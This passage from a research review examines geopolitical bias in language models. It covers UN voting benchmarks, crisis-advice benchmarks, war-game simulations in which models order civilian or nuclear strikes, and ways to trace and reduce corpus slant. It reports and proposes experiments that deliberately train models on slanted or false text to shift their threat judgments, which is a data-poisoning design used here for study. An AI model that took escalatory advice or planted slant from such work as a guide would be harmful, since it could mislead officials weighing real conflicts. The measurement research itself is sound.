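| Kosovo over Serbia | 69% | 73% | 70% |

The percentages leave out pairs of answers that favoured neither country. The smaller set has only about 30 pairs per row, so a figure below roughly 68 percent could easily arise by chance from an even split. By that test, only Ukraine and Kosovo clearly keep their leads when Claude can't see the names.

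Hiding the names barely changed the overall scores for unevenness, but it made the direction of the bias less certain. Names such as Iran or China may bias how Claude interprets the answers, or they may help it interpret them correctly, and the experiment can't distinguish between these effects. A different prompt to Claude also reversed the result for three contested pairs, including China and Taiwan. One invented country, Aurelia, came out ahead of its invented rival 76 percent of the time, so a name's connotations may be enough to produce a modest lead.

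### Judging the great powers by their votes

Choi and colleagues, whose standard is how states really voted, used 722 records from the UN Security Council and asked about its five permanent members: China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. The four models, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3, Mistral Small and Qwen3 30B, are small or old by current standards. Each completed five tasks:

- choosing the more "uncooperative" or "irresponsible" of two states in each of eight Council functions;
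- ranking the five states by their contribution to a subject such as human rights, or as its worst actor;
- casting a state's vote on 66 draft resolutions that had failed;
- guessing which state had vetoed a resolution that in reality had passed;
- writing headlines, which the researchers compared with headlines written to support or oppose each state.

Across all tasks combined, the models leaned against China and Russia and toward the three Western members, but the results were less consistent from task to task. In the headline task, all four models leaned in the expected direction for Russia and France, but the differences were tiny. In the voting task, GPT-4o mini had China and Russia vote "no" far more often than they really did, while the other three models made China slightly more supportive than its record.

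The models also predicted too many "yes" votes for almost every state. They overestimated support from ten elected members, including Japan, Malta and Ghana, by an average of 0.09 to 0.19 points per draft, where 1 means predicting "yes" for a state that voted "no". The overestimate for the United States was 0.24 to 0.37 points. Some of the apparent favour toward Western states therefore comes from a general tendency to predict that governments will vote "yes".

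The veto task comes closest to a question about future hostility, because the model has to predict which state would obstruct the others. The table shows each model's guesses as shares of its total:

| Model | Russia | United States | China | France and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 89% | 3% | 5% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 68% | 11% | 18% | 2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 54% | 32% | 12% | 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 60% | 2% | 2% |

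Choi and colleagues count every guess as a lean against the state named, since nobody vetoed these resolutions. But the question forces the model to name a state, and Russia has cast more vetoes since the Cold War than any other member. Britain and France last cast one in 1989. A well-informed forecaster would therefore name Russia often and Britain almost never. The format also exaggerates small differences, because a model that assigned Russia a 45 percent probability and the United States 40 percent would name Russia every time.

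### Are votes a fair baseline?

For the two ranking tasks, Choi and colleagues calculated a "correct" order of the five states from how each voted on the 66 failed drafts. A "yes" earns 0.5 points, an abstention 0 and a "no" −1. They then adjusted each state's points for how often it proposed resolutions on the subject, because they assumed that a state's vote for its own proposal is partly selfish.

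This method ranks China first in six of seven subjects, including international law and human rights, and ranks the United States last on human rights and terrorism. A model that ranked France above China on human rights would therefore count as biased against China.

Council votes are hard to accept as a general standard. A vote shows how a government behaved in the Council, while a question about human rights also concerns how it treats people at home. A "no" vote isn't always uncooperative, because a draft can be one-sided or badly written. The record also leaves out drafts that sponsors never put to a vote because they expected a veto. Votes are a much better baseline for predicting votes.

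The scoring also makes some of the pattern inevitable, because any disagreement with the baseline about a state's rank moves a first-ranked state down and a last-ranked state up. If a model ranked the five states at random in each subject, China would land below its baseline about 74 percent of the time and the United States above its baseline about 69 percent of the time. With the real models, each of these happened in 27 of 28 cases, or 96 percent. The models therefore lean relative to the votes, but the raw counts overstate how much.

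The same scoring hides how harshly the models judged Russia. All four chose Russia as the worst of the five states in at least seven of the eight Council functions. The voting record also ranks Russia last in five of these functions, so the test counts those judgments as neutral and records only a mild lean. Under an equal-treatment standard, the same answers would look heavily slanted against Russia.

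### Rival accounts of past events

Records can't settle many historical disputes because the governments involved agree on what happened but disagree about what it means. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) collected 109 events disputed in this way involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union, including the First Opium War, the Korean War and early American sanctions on communist China. For each event, a model read a neutral description and two national viewpoints, without being told which country held which. It could choose either viewpoint, call both equally correct or call both misleading.

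On the events that involved the United States and China, the models answered as follows:

| Model | American view | Chinese view | Both equally correct | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 81% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| GigaChat Max | 71% | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31% | 21% | 38% | 10% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29% | 24% | 43% | 5% |

The developer's nationality doesn't explain these results. GigaChat is Russian, but it preferred the American view, including in 64 percent of its answers about disputes with the Soviet Union. Llama is American and most often treated the two sides as equal. Salnikov and colleagues conclude that models have an explicit bias toward the United States, but that describes two of the models much better than the others.

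The figures also rest on only 14 events, with three answers to each. Unlike a role swap, the test gives the two countries different arguments. A model might choose the American view because it is American, because the evidence for it is stronger or because it is better written. Language models wrote some of the viewpoints, and the researchers checked and edited them.

Asking for fairness had little effect. Telling GPT-4o mini to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes moved its preference for the American view from 81 to 83 percent, a change of one answer out of 42. But when told to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four models chose the Chinese view at least 92 percent of the time. Models can evidently recognise a national viewpoint and adopt it on request, so a general inability to follow instructions doesn't explain why they didn't become neutral. Unlike the patriot instruction, the instruction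 to be unbiased doesn't indicate which answer to choose.

Labelling each viewpoint with its country changed the results more. GigaChat's preference for the American view fell from 71 to 14 percent, and it mostly called the two views equally correct instead. Its earlier choices were apparently based on the arguments rather than the country's name, and the labels made it less likely to choose a side.

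The researchers then swapped the labels, so that China's argument appeared as the American position and vice versa. Llama called both positions misleading in 76 percent of its answers and Qwen in 67 percent. Salnikov and colleagues suggest that the models may have been confused, but this could also be a correct response, because each argument was attributed to the wrong country.

### What models tell states to do

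The main test of the advice models give is *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and the data company Scale AI. It has 400 scenarios, divided equally among escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a state has declared a border treaty void and its neighbour insists that the matter is settled. The model has to advise the first state either to accept the border or to move troops into the disputed area. The researchers filled in different countries to turn the 400 scenarios into 66,473 questions.

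The seven models differed most on escalation. When they could recommend force, a threat of force or neither, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force most often, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more restrained. Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly recommended the threat. Even within the Llama family, the 8B model recommended force 26 percentage points more often than the larger one.

The advice also depended on which state was asking. When given only two options, Gemini, Qwen2 and the small Llama recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, Russia or India. The models were also generally less likely to advise China and Russia to intervene abroad. However, they gave uncooperative advice slightly more often to China, Russia and India than to the United States and Britain, although every model recommended cooperation to all five states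 more than 75 percent of the time.

Some scenarios suited only some countries, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only those that applied to all five and got much the same results. They don't claim that any answer is correct, so the benchmark can't show whether the models are too aggressive toward one state or too cautious toward another. All the questions were in English.

Developers have since replaced all seven models. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) added DeepSeek V3 in *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* and found it among the more escalatory models. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that the country pattern held across the eight models and adds France to the states that received more escalatory advice. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* describes a plan to keep testing new releases, but the published country results still come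 from models at least a generation old.

### Restrained advice and hostile portrayals

The models' restrained advice to China and Russia is consistent with their harsh judgments of those states in other tests. The benchmark varies which state receives the advice, while the other tests vary which state is judged.

Suppose a model treats Belmark as the aggressor in the Tarn valley. It may well advise Belmark's foreign minister to pull back the missiles, and it may advise Averland's to make a show of force. The benchmark would record restrained advice to Belmark and escalatory advice to Averland, and someone who looked only at those scores might think the model judged Averland more harshly.

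Other explanations fit the same results. A model may have learned from its training text that the United States and Britain often use force abroad, and its advice may be a prediction of what they would do. The advice may also reflect an assumption that stronger states can escalate more safely, although this wouldn't explain why Britain got more aggressive advice than China. Jensen and colleagues suspect that a country's type of government matters, but draw no firm conclusion.

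Varying the country advised and its opponent separately would help distinguish between these explanations. If models recommend force to most countries more often when the opponent is Russia, they probably treat Russia as a threat. If only the country advised matters, they are more likely to be imitating how each state behaves. Much of the necessary data may exist, because the benchmark's questions already name both countries. Jensen and colleagues reported the results only by country advised and left the effect of the opponent to future work.

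### Region, settings and instructions

Countries might influence a model's military choices even when the prompt doesn't name them. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), six anonymous states fought an air war over 14 turns. The scenario was set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, and was otherwise identical. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played all six states in 30 games, ten per region.

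Location had no detectable effect on attacks against purely civilian targets such as hospitals. The choice of model mattered much more. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 such attacks per game, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90.

The results were different for targets with both civilian and military uses, such as power stations and railways. The three models didn't differ reliably from one another, but two of them attacked these targets more often in some regions than in others. Gemini attacked them 82 percent more often in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and 56 percent more often in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. Llama attacked them 48 percent more often in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. Perhaps a region's associations matter more where the law leaves room for judgment. But there were only ten games per region, and because the states were anonymous, the experiment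 can't show a bias toward any particular state. Half of the 30 available actions were military strikes, which may also have encouraged the violence.

How much a model escalates is easy to change. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a similar war game with eight states, all played by a small Mistral model. Their scale gives negative points for peace talks and 60 for a nuclear attack. They ran ten games under each of several conditions:

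| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Planning prompt about unintended responses | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Prompt to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Lowering the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, made extreme actions rarer. Adding fewer than 50 words about de-escalation eliminated nuclear attacks.

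Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one weak model in one game and doesn't measure whether the calmer states achieved their aims. They also didn't report whether the changes affected all countries equally. If a de-escalation prompt cut how often the model recommended force to Averland from 60 to 30 percent, and to Belmark from 40 to 20 percent, the model would still recommend force to Averland one and a half times as often as to Belmark.

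Given these results, a difference between two models on the CFPD benchmark may partly reflect their settings. An official who uses a carefully written prompt may also get quite different advice from what the benchmark recorded.

### Crisis simulations with newer models

Several simulations from 2026 use more capable models, but they are better suited to comparing models than to testing national bias. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash through simulated nuclear crises totaling more than 300 turns. According to the summary in Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), all three readily crossed the nuclear threshold.

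Touchent's experiment shows that the language of the discussion can change a model's advice even when neither country is real. Nine models advised Alpha, which has nuclear weapons, on the last move of a game against Beta, which has none and can't retaliate. In one version, Alpha is already winning, so a nuclear strike would gain it almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the strike in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese runs. For Gemini Pro 3.1, the figures were 53 and 13 percent. Most of the other models recommended it nearly every time in every language.

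To find out whether the language of the question or of the reasoning mattered more, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to think in. The table shows how often it recommended the strike:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

The language of reasoning had a much larger effect. When reasoning in Japanese, Claude often raised moral objections to killing civilians, though the prompt did not include them. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki left this association in the training data, although no model mentioned either city. The wording of the instruction also mattered a great deal. Telling Claude to do all its analysis in English raised the rate for English prompts from 40 to 93 percent.

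Alpha and Beta are invented, so these results don't show slant toward any real state. But an auditor who asked a model to advise Japan in Japanese and the United States in English could mistake an effect of the language for slant toward a country.

Two other simulations use real countries. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) includes a crisis between the United States, China and Taiwan. In the first round, the American player's options range from sanctions on Chinese Communist Party members to a complete halt in semiconductor exports. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) has eight models play six roles in a dispute over Greenland's sovereignty, and compares their choices with how governments behaved in territorial crises between 1945 and 2015.

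These designs are more realistic than a dispute between Alpha and Beta, but they make national bias harder to isolate. Each player has its own position, strength and options, so if a model plays the United States more aggressively than Denmark, the difference may have nothing to do with national bias. Comparison with real crises shows whether the model behaves like a government, but a match doesn't rule out bias, because governments also misjudge their rivals.

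The CFPD benchmark therefore remains the best evidence on how advice varies by country, even though it tested old models. A useful update would run its scenarios on current models, swap the countries wherever the scenario still makes sense, and report results for each pairing of client and opponent.

### Asking directly about threat

None of the larger tests has models estimate how likely a named state is to attack. Models judge acts that have already happened in the legal scenarios, judge whose account is right in the historical events, and recommend a response to a danger already described in the CFPD benchmark. The veto task involves a prediction, but blocking a resolution is very different from starting a war. Researchers who infer a model's threat judgments from its blame or advice are making an assumption that nobody has properly tested.

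A researcher could test this directly by giving a model the same report of troop movements with different countries' names and asking for the probability of an attack within 30 days. If the probabilities differed, that would show that the names affect the model's estimate. To tell whether the difference was slant or a fair use of each state's history, the researcher would also need to know whether an attack followed.

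With enough forecasts, researchers can check a model's accuracy for each country separately. Suppose a model gives a 30 percent chance to each of 200 possible border incidents started by Averland and each of 200 started by Belmark. If Averland then starts 60 and Belmark starts 30, the model was accurate about Averland but overestimated the risk from Belmark by a factor of two. This method allows for real differences between states and doesn't require anyone to decide who was to blame.

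Finding enough cases is difficult because invasions are rare and a model may remember how past crises ended. Researchers could instead ask models about smaller, more frequent events, such as airspace violations, missile tests and military exercises, and wait a few months for the outcomes.

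## Can measured corpus slant predict a model's threat assessments and crisis advice?

Nobody knows yet. As of early December 2026, no published study has scored how a model's own training corpus treats each country and then checked whether those scores predict the model's threat estimates or crisis advice. Researchers could run this test on an open model, but they would need to include dozens of countries, and even a strong correlation would leave the cause uncertain. An experiment that adds slanted text to the training data in increasing amounts would be more informative.

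### The missing link

Studies have tested parts of the link between corpus slant and a model's threat assessments and crisis advice, but not the whole link. Waight et al. changed a model's opinions of China by training it on scripted news. Ceron et al. found an average correlation of 0.88 between the stances of corpora and models across eight policy issues, but did not examine stances toward countries. Abboud et al. and Jensen et al. found that models' blame and advice vary by country, but neither study measured a corpus.

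*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) compared the output of an early OLMo model with its training documents. Among the clothes and foods that the model linked to many cultures, those mentioned in more documents tended to be linked to more cultures (rank correlations of 0.52 for clothing and 0.36 for food). Simple counts from a corpus can therefore predict some of what a model writes about groups, although they don't measure how favourably the corpus describes those groups.

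*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports an experiment on territorial disputes in which models received state media articles along with the question. The answers shifted toward the claims of the country that published the articles, most strongly when the articles were in English. This is good evidence that slanted text can change a model's judgment between two states, but the text was in the prompt, not the training data.

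These results don't answer the question, partly because liking a state is different from thinking it harmless. *Framing the world*, a study of how the Chinese newspaper People's Daily portrayed foreign states from 1950 to 2019, points out that coverage can be respectful but still focus on threat. A corpus full of admiring articles about Belmark's new missiles might raise a model's estimate of the chance that Belmark will fire them.

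### A regression across countries

Olmo 3 is the obvious model to test because both its pretraining and its post-training data are public. Researchers would score the corpus for slant toward several dozen states. They would then ask the model how likely each state is to attack, using identical reports with the countries' roles swapped. Averaging over a state's opponents gives it a single threat score. The regression is:

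threat = a + b × slant + c × conduct + d × ln(mentions) + error

If slant runs from −1 (hostile) to +1 (favourable) and *b* is −10, lowering a state's slant score by 0.5 raises its estimated chance of attacking by 5 percentage points, with conduct and number of mentions held constant.

The slant score has to come from the training text, because a model's intended audience is a poor guide to what the model has learned. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared four models built on Google's Gemma 3, including Lapa, adapted for Ukrainian users, and Saiga, adapted for Russian ones. It tested them on ten disputed wartime narratives, such as the denial of atrocities in Bucha. When questioned in Russian, Lapa resisted Russian disinformation the least and Saiga the most. The models also differed in how their developers trained them, so this result doesn't show that slanted text has no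 effect.

Predicting advice requires a separate regression with two slant scores, one for the state that receives the advice and one for its opponent. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) offers another useful type of question, which changes only the foreign state that supports a policy. If a model rates a plan for joint patrols lower when Belmark endorses it, Belmark's name has affected the rating.

### Other explanations for a correlation

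The most serious confounder is states' own conduct. A state that often attacks its neighbours will get hostile coverage, and a good forecaster will also give it a higher threat score. Researchers can control for conduct by counting the military disputes each state has started, but this works only if conduct and slant are not too closely correlated. If conduct explains three quarters of the variation in slant, the standard error of *b* doubles, and the study needs about four times as many countries for the same precision. A slant score that depends less on conduct would help, such as the share of each state's reported attacks that writers condemn.

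How often a country appears in the corpus can also affect how a model compares it with others. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found 441 million mentions of China in the OLMo-2 corpus and 6.8 million of Luxembourg. They trained small models on web text plus examples of questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to choose the country they had seen more often, which would be France. Later they favoured whichever country came first or last in the question, and after that most of their choices depended on the countries' real sizes.

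Even late in training, Chan and colleagues' models were more accurate when the right answer was also the more frequent one. A model asked to name the likelier aggressor might similarly favor the country mentioned more often. Controlling for how often each country is mentioned would help, as would reversing the order of the countries and asking about one potential attacker at a time.

Post-training could add preferences that happen to match the corpus. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026), which placed models on a scale built from United Nations votes, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet were further from the United States than from any other permanent member of the Security Council. DeepSeek was closest to France. The paper suggests that the models may have absorbed humanitarian language in pretraining or learned to give agreeable answers in post-training, but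 its design can't distinguish between these explanations. With Olmo 3, researchers could score the post-training data for each country as well.

Prompt language is easier to control, because researchers can ask every question and score the corpus text in one language, then repeat the test in another. But when they compare countries through their own languages, countries that share a language also share a score. Chupilkin's map covers 197 countries and territories, but its scores come from at most 112 languages, so it contains far fewer than 197 independent observations.

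### How many countries are enough?

A standard approximation gives the number of countries needed to detect a correlation *r* with 80 percent power, meaning that the study would find a real correlation of that size four times out of five:

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / (½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)))]² + 3

For a correlation of 0.5, the lower part of the fraction is 0.549, and *n* comes to about 29. Each control variable adds roughly one more country, so the regression above would need 31. The same formula shows what smaller studies could detect:

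| Number of countries | Smallest correlation detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.85 |
| 14 | 0.69 |
| 29 | 0.50 |
| 85 | 0.30 |

The five permanent members of the Security Council are therefore too few to settle the question, and so are the eight countries that Bladon and Bent used. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) has results for 14 countries across eight families of models, but that is still too few countries to reliably detect a moderate correlation. A single country could also dominate the result. In one part of the benchmark, Israel's average rate was 22.1 percent, more than twice the next highest (9.1 percent, for France).

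Asking more questions makes each threat score more precise but doesn't add countries. Twenty-nine countries form 406 pairs but have only 29 slant scores, so treating the pairs as independent would greatly overstate the certainty of the result. One safeguard is a permutation test, which shuffles the slant scores among the countries thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled scores predict threat as well as the real ones.

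Measurement error raises the number further. If the errors in the two scores are random and unrelated, they weaken the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of slant × reliability of threat)

A score's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences. With reliabilities of 0.6 for slant and 0.8 for threat, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.35, and detecting it would take 63 countries. The world has more states than that, but many small ones rarely appear in text about military threats, so their slant scores would be the least reliable.

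Some errors would instead create a correlation. The classifier that scores the corpus is a language model, probably trained on much the same web pages as the model under test. If both are biased against the name Belmark, the country will get a hostile slant score and a high threat score even if the corpus isn't slanted against it. Hiding country names from the classifier would reduce this risk.

### Increasing the dose

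An experiment avoids most of these problems because the researchers control how much slanted text each model gets. They could give copies of one base model the same amount of continued pretraining. Text hostile to Belmark would make up 0, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 percent of the added material, with ordinary web text filling the rest. Every copy would then go through identical post-training and answer the same crisis questions.

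Other copies should receive neutral reports of the same events, in the same amounts. If neutral reports raise the threat estimate as much as hostile ones, the cause is the events or the extra mentions of Belmark, not the slant. A third set of copies, trained on text hostile to Averland, would show whether the effect reverses. Three repetitions of each condition would take 39 training runs, including three with no added news.

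The results might look like this for the copies that read text hostile to Belmark:

| Hostile share of added text | Estimated chance that Belmark attacks | How often the model advises Averland to use force |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 31% | 20% |
| 1% | 38% | 21% |
| 10% | 47% | 29% |
| 100% | 50% | 34% |

In this invented example, a 1 percent share raises the threat estimate by 8 points but hardly changes the advice. An auditor would miss the effect by testing only the advice, or overstate the immediate danger by testing only the threat estimate.

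Some evidence suggests that a model's beliefs and actions can respond differently to training data. *Social Priors* (2026) tested two collections of antisocial documents at the same five shares, with three training runs per condition. At 1 percent, models trained on either collection endorsed the related beliefs about people 64.4 percent of the time, compared with 13.3 percent after web text alone. But in a behavioural test that involved sending money, they sent an average of $4.38 with one collection and $5.41 with the other. Increasing the share to 100 percent lowered those amounts only to $3.51 and $4.88.

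The timing of the tests also matters. *Layer of Truth* (2025) added false facts during continued pretraining, such as the claim that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. Models gave the false answer more often as the share of false text rose, up to about 64 percent of the time in a model with 7 billion parameters. Within a single training run, however, the answers changed in sudden jumps. A crisis experiment should therefore test several saved versions of a model, since a single version might come from just before or just after a jump.

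Invented countries would make the cleanest test, since a model has no record of their conduct and its post-training can't have covered them. But the model would also have no prior knowledge to weigh against the new text, so the effect would probably be larger than for Russia or China. Running the experiment on both real and invented countries would show how much existing knowledge reduces the effect.

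A rising curve would show that slanted text can change threat estimates or advice, and roughly how much slanted text is needed. It would not show how much of an existing model's behaviour comes from its corpus, because continued pretraining probably exaggerates the effect of each document.

### Tracing answers back to documents

Researchers can search the training data for text that matches a model's answer without doing the new training. The most complete tool for this is Liu, Blanton and colleagues' *OLMoTrace* (2025), which searches all 3.2 billion training documents of an OLMo model in about 4.5 seconds. It finds the longest passages that an answer shares word for word with the training data, keeps the most unusual ones and shows up to ten documents for each. Liu and colleagues warn against treating these documents as the cause of an answer.

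Matching a model's answers word for word against its training data works poorly for crisis questions. An estimate of "70 percent" appears in many documents about other things, so a match doesn't explain why the model gave that number. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used *OLMoTrace* on a model's moral judgments and found most of the matching text in the reasoning and explanations, and much less in the final decisions. The tool could still show whether a model's explanation repeats a foreign ministry's phrases.

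Other systems retrieve documents that are similar in meaning to an answer, so they would catch a paraphrase of the Belmark ministry's account. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses this approach with the model's own internal representations, but describes it as a proxy for influence, not a causal explanation. A page can closely resemble an answer without having affected it.

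Influence functions aim at the causal question, which is how the answer would change if a document had been missing from training. For a document and an answer, the estimate is:

influence = g(answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(document)

Each *g* is a gradient, which lists how much a small change to each of the model's internal numbers would change its error on that text. *H* describes how those numbers interact. If the two gradients point the same way after adjusting for *H*, training on the document made the answer more likely. For a large model, *H* is far too big to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it.

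In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three approximations of influence by training small models with and without sentences of a chosen kind. They checked whether those sentences ranked among the ten most influential for answers that only the models trained with them got right. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86 percent of the top ten were of the chosen kind. For facts that link two names, such as a country and its capital, the best result was 35 percent with one corpus and 26 percent with Wikipedia. With Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names.

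Researchers who trace the answer "Belmark will attack" back to training documents might therefore find mostly pages that mention Belmark for some other reason. Swapping the two states' roles could help. Sindlinger and colleagues got better results for some grammatical patterns by comparing each document's influence on two nearly identical sentences. Researchers could likewise rank documents by how much more they support "Belmark will attack" than "Averland will attack".

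Slant is also harder to trace than a single fact because it is spread over many similar documents. If 300 websites reprint one ministry's account, removing any single copy changes almost nothing, so an attribution method may give every copy a low score even though the 300 together changed the model's answer. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) identifies such redundancy as one reason attribution methods perform poorly. It also describes a standard check, which is to retrain models on random subsets of the data and see whether the scores predict the models' outputs.

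Tracing is therefore most useful for choosing what to test. Researchers could use it to find a group of documents that seems to push a model toward blaming Belmark, then train one model without that group and another without a random group of the same size. If only the first model's threat estimate falls, the traced documents were part of the cause.

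## How can slant be reduced without adopting one state's view?

Developers can try to reduce geopolitical slant by changing the training data, the post-training or how a chatbot composes its answers. Each method needs a reference point, and a badly chosen one would replace Belmark's slant with Averland's. There is little evidence that any of these methods works on disputes between states. One developer filtered Russian propaganda out of its corpus but didn't measure the effect, and the largest companies test for even-handedness mainly on American politics.

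### Filtering one state's propaganda

The Latvian company Tilde built TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM*, published in March 2026, describes two filters against Russian state propaganda. Tilde's researchers know of no earlier model whose developers did the same.

The first filter removed whole websites, in every language. Its blacklists included the Pravda network, the Russian state-controlled outlets that the European Union has banned since March 2022, and sites that Latvia's media regulator has blocked. Tilde describes this step as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice, although the EU wrote the ban for broadcasting and distribution, not model training.

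The second filter applied only to Russian. The researchers still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian text in the remaining pages, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method for grouping words that tend to occur together. They deleted every cluster whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

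Tilde argues in its defence that Russian law has already filtered the Russian web. Public opposition to the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison, so pages on the subject mostly repeat the state's view, whatever Russians privately think. Training on them as they stand would treat the result of censorship as public opinion. The argument is good, and it applies to any country that punishes dissent.

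The filter only loosely matches the argument for it, though, because it selects by subject and so deletes pages that condemn the war along with pages that celebrate it. In FineWeb-2, one of Tilde's sources, independent outlets supply 4.2 percent of the Russian-language pages from state media, or roughly 290,000 pages. Many probably come from foreign broadcasters' Russian services, which Russian censors don't control. The filter would also treat war reporting by Meduza, an independent Russian news site based in Riga, like that of a Kremlin newspaper.

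Tilde also justifies singling out Russian by saying that text in its other languages comes from places where people can express a range of views. The figures in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* make that doubtful for some of them:

| Language | Share of all pages that come from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 91.4% |
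| Hungarian | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |

A rule based on media control would have covered all four languages, while Tilde's topic filter covered one. The four countries are not equivalent, though, because state control of some outlets is much less severe than imprisoning critics.

The strongest objection to the filter is that it favours one side. It removed most of the Russian text about the war from TildeOpen's training data but left in Ukrainian, Polish and Latvian text about it. A model trained this way might describe Russia's position poorly, which would hinder a diplomat who has to answer it. The researchers acknowledge that they may also have lost social and cultural detail from places such as Russian forums.

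Nobody knows whether the filter worked, because Tilde couldn't afford to train a second model without it and ran no test of political bias. Tilde warns that TildeOpen may still produce Russian propaganda. A cheaper test would be to continue pretraining two copies of a small model on Russian text, including the deleted 5 percent for only one of them. Researchers could then check both copies for slant and for how accurately they describe each government's position.

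Filtering a corpus also can't control what a chatbot finds on the web. Tilde cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Filtering wouldn't stop a chatbot from finding those claims through live search.

### Rebalancing, labelling and licensing

Rebalancing keeps both sides' text but changes the proportions. Tilde did this for languages, training its model on text in smaller languages up to 2.5 times. It set that limit because, by its account, models become more likely to memorise documents that appear three or four times in training.

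That limit makes it hard to rebalance sources by repetition alone. In the newest English crawls, controlled outlets supply 93 percent of the state-media pages and independent ones about 6 percent. Showing each independent page 2.5 times would raise their share to:

(2.5 × 6) / (2.5 × 6 + 93) ≈ 14%

Making the shares equal would require repeating the smaller share about 15 times. For English articles from Russian and Ukrainian outlets, each Ukrainian article would have to be repeated 53 times. The developer could instead delete 98 percent of the Russian articles, but the model would then have less information about the other subjects they cover.

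Somebody also has to choose how much weight each state's sources get. Equal weight would give Luxembourg's press as much influence as China's, while weighting by population would give a few governments most of the text. Favouring independent outlets would mostly add the views of countries that can afford large public broadcasters, and independence from a government doesn't remove national slant, as Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott found in American newspapers.

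Labelling documents by origin gives the model more information without changing the proportions of sources in the training data. The developer puts a short note before each document, such as "Belmark Herald, state-owned, 2026", and the model learns to predict the text that follows. It can then learn that "spy plane" is typical of the Herald and "patrol plane" of the Courier. Without labels, it would learn only that one term is more common. The model also keeps the information it needs to explain Belmark's position.

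But labels don't determine how the model writes when a user's question has no label. It might use the most common wording, or the voice it learned in post-training. Labels are also hard to get right, because many web addresses don't reveal a country and experts disagree about some outlets. A hotel's page that copies text from the foreign ministry, for example, would carry the hotel's label. The method's effect on geopolitical slant appears to be untested.

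Developers can pay to license the archives of independent news publishers that block crawlers, which restores reporting that no filter or label can recover. Licensing costs money, so it favours large companies and publishers in widely spoken languages. Whoever negotiates the contracts also determines the balance of the corpus. If a company licensed the Averland Courier because it sells well abroad, and found no paper in Belmark worth licensing, the corpus would gain accurate reporting but also more of Averland's slant.

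### Tests of even-handedness

Cleaner data may not be enough. Bladon and Bent found that Qwen's preference for China became visible only after post-training. Companies already test their finished assistants for political bias, and these tests are the most developed part of the field.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair request the same task from opposing positions, such as an essay arguing for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one arguing for the Republicans'. Another model grades whether the two answers show similar depth, engagement and evidence. A model that wrote three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would fail.

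Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94 percent, GPT-5 in 89 percent and Llama 4 in 66 percent. The differences among the top four are too small to matter. The test conditions also differed. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their companies' system prompts (standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation), while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one.

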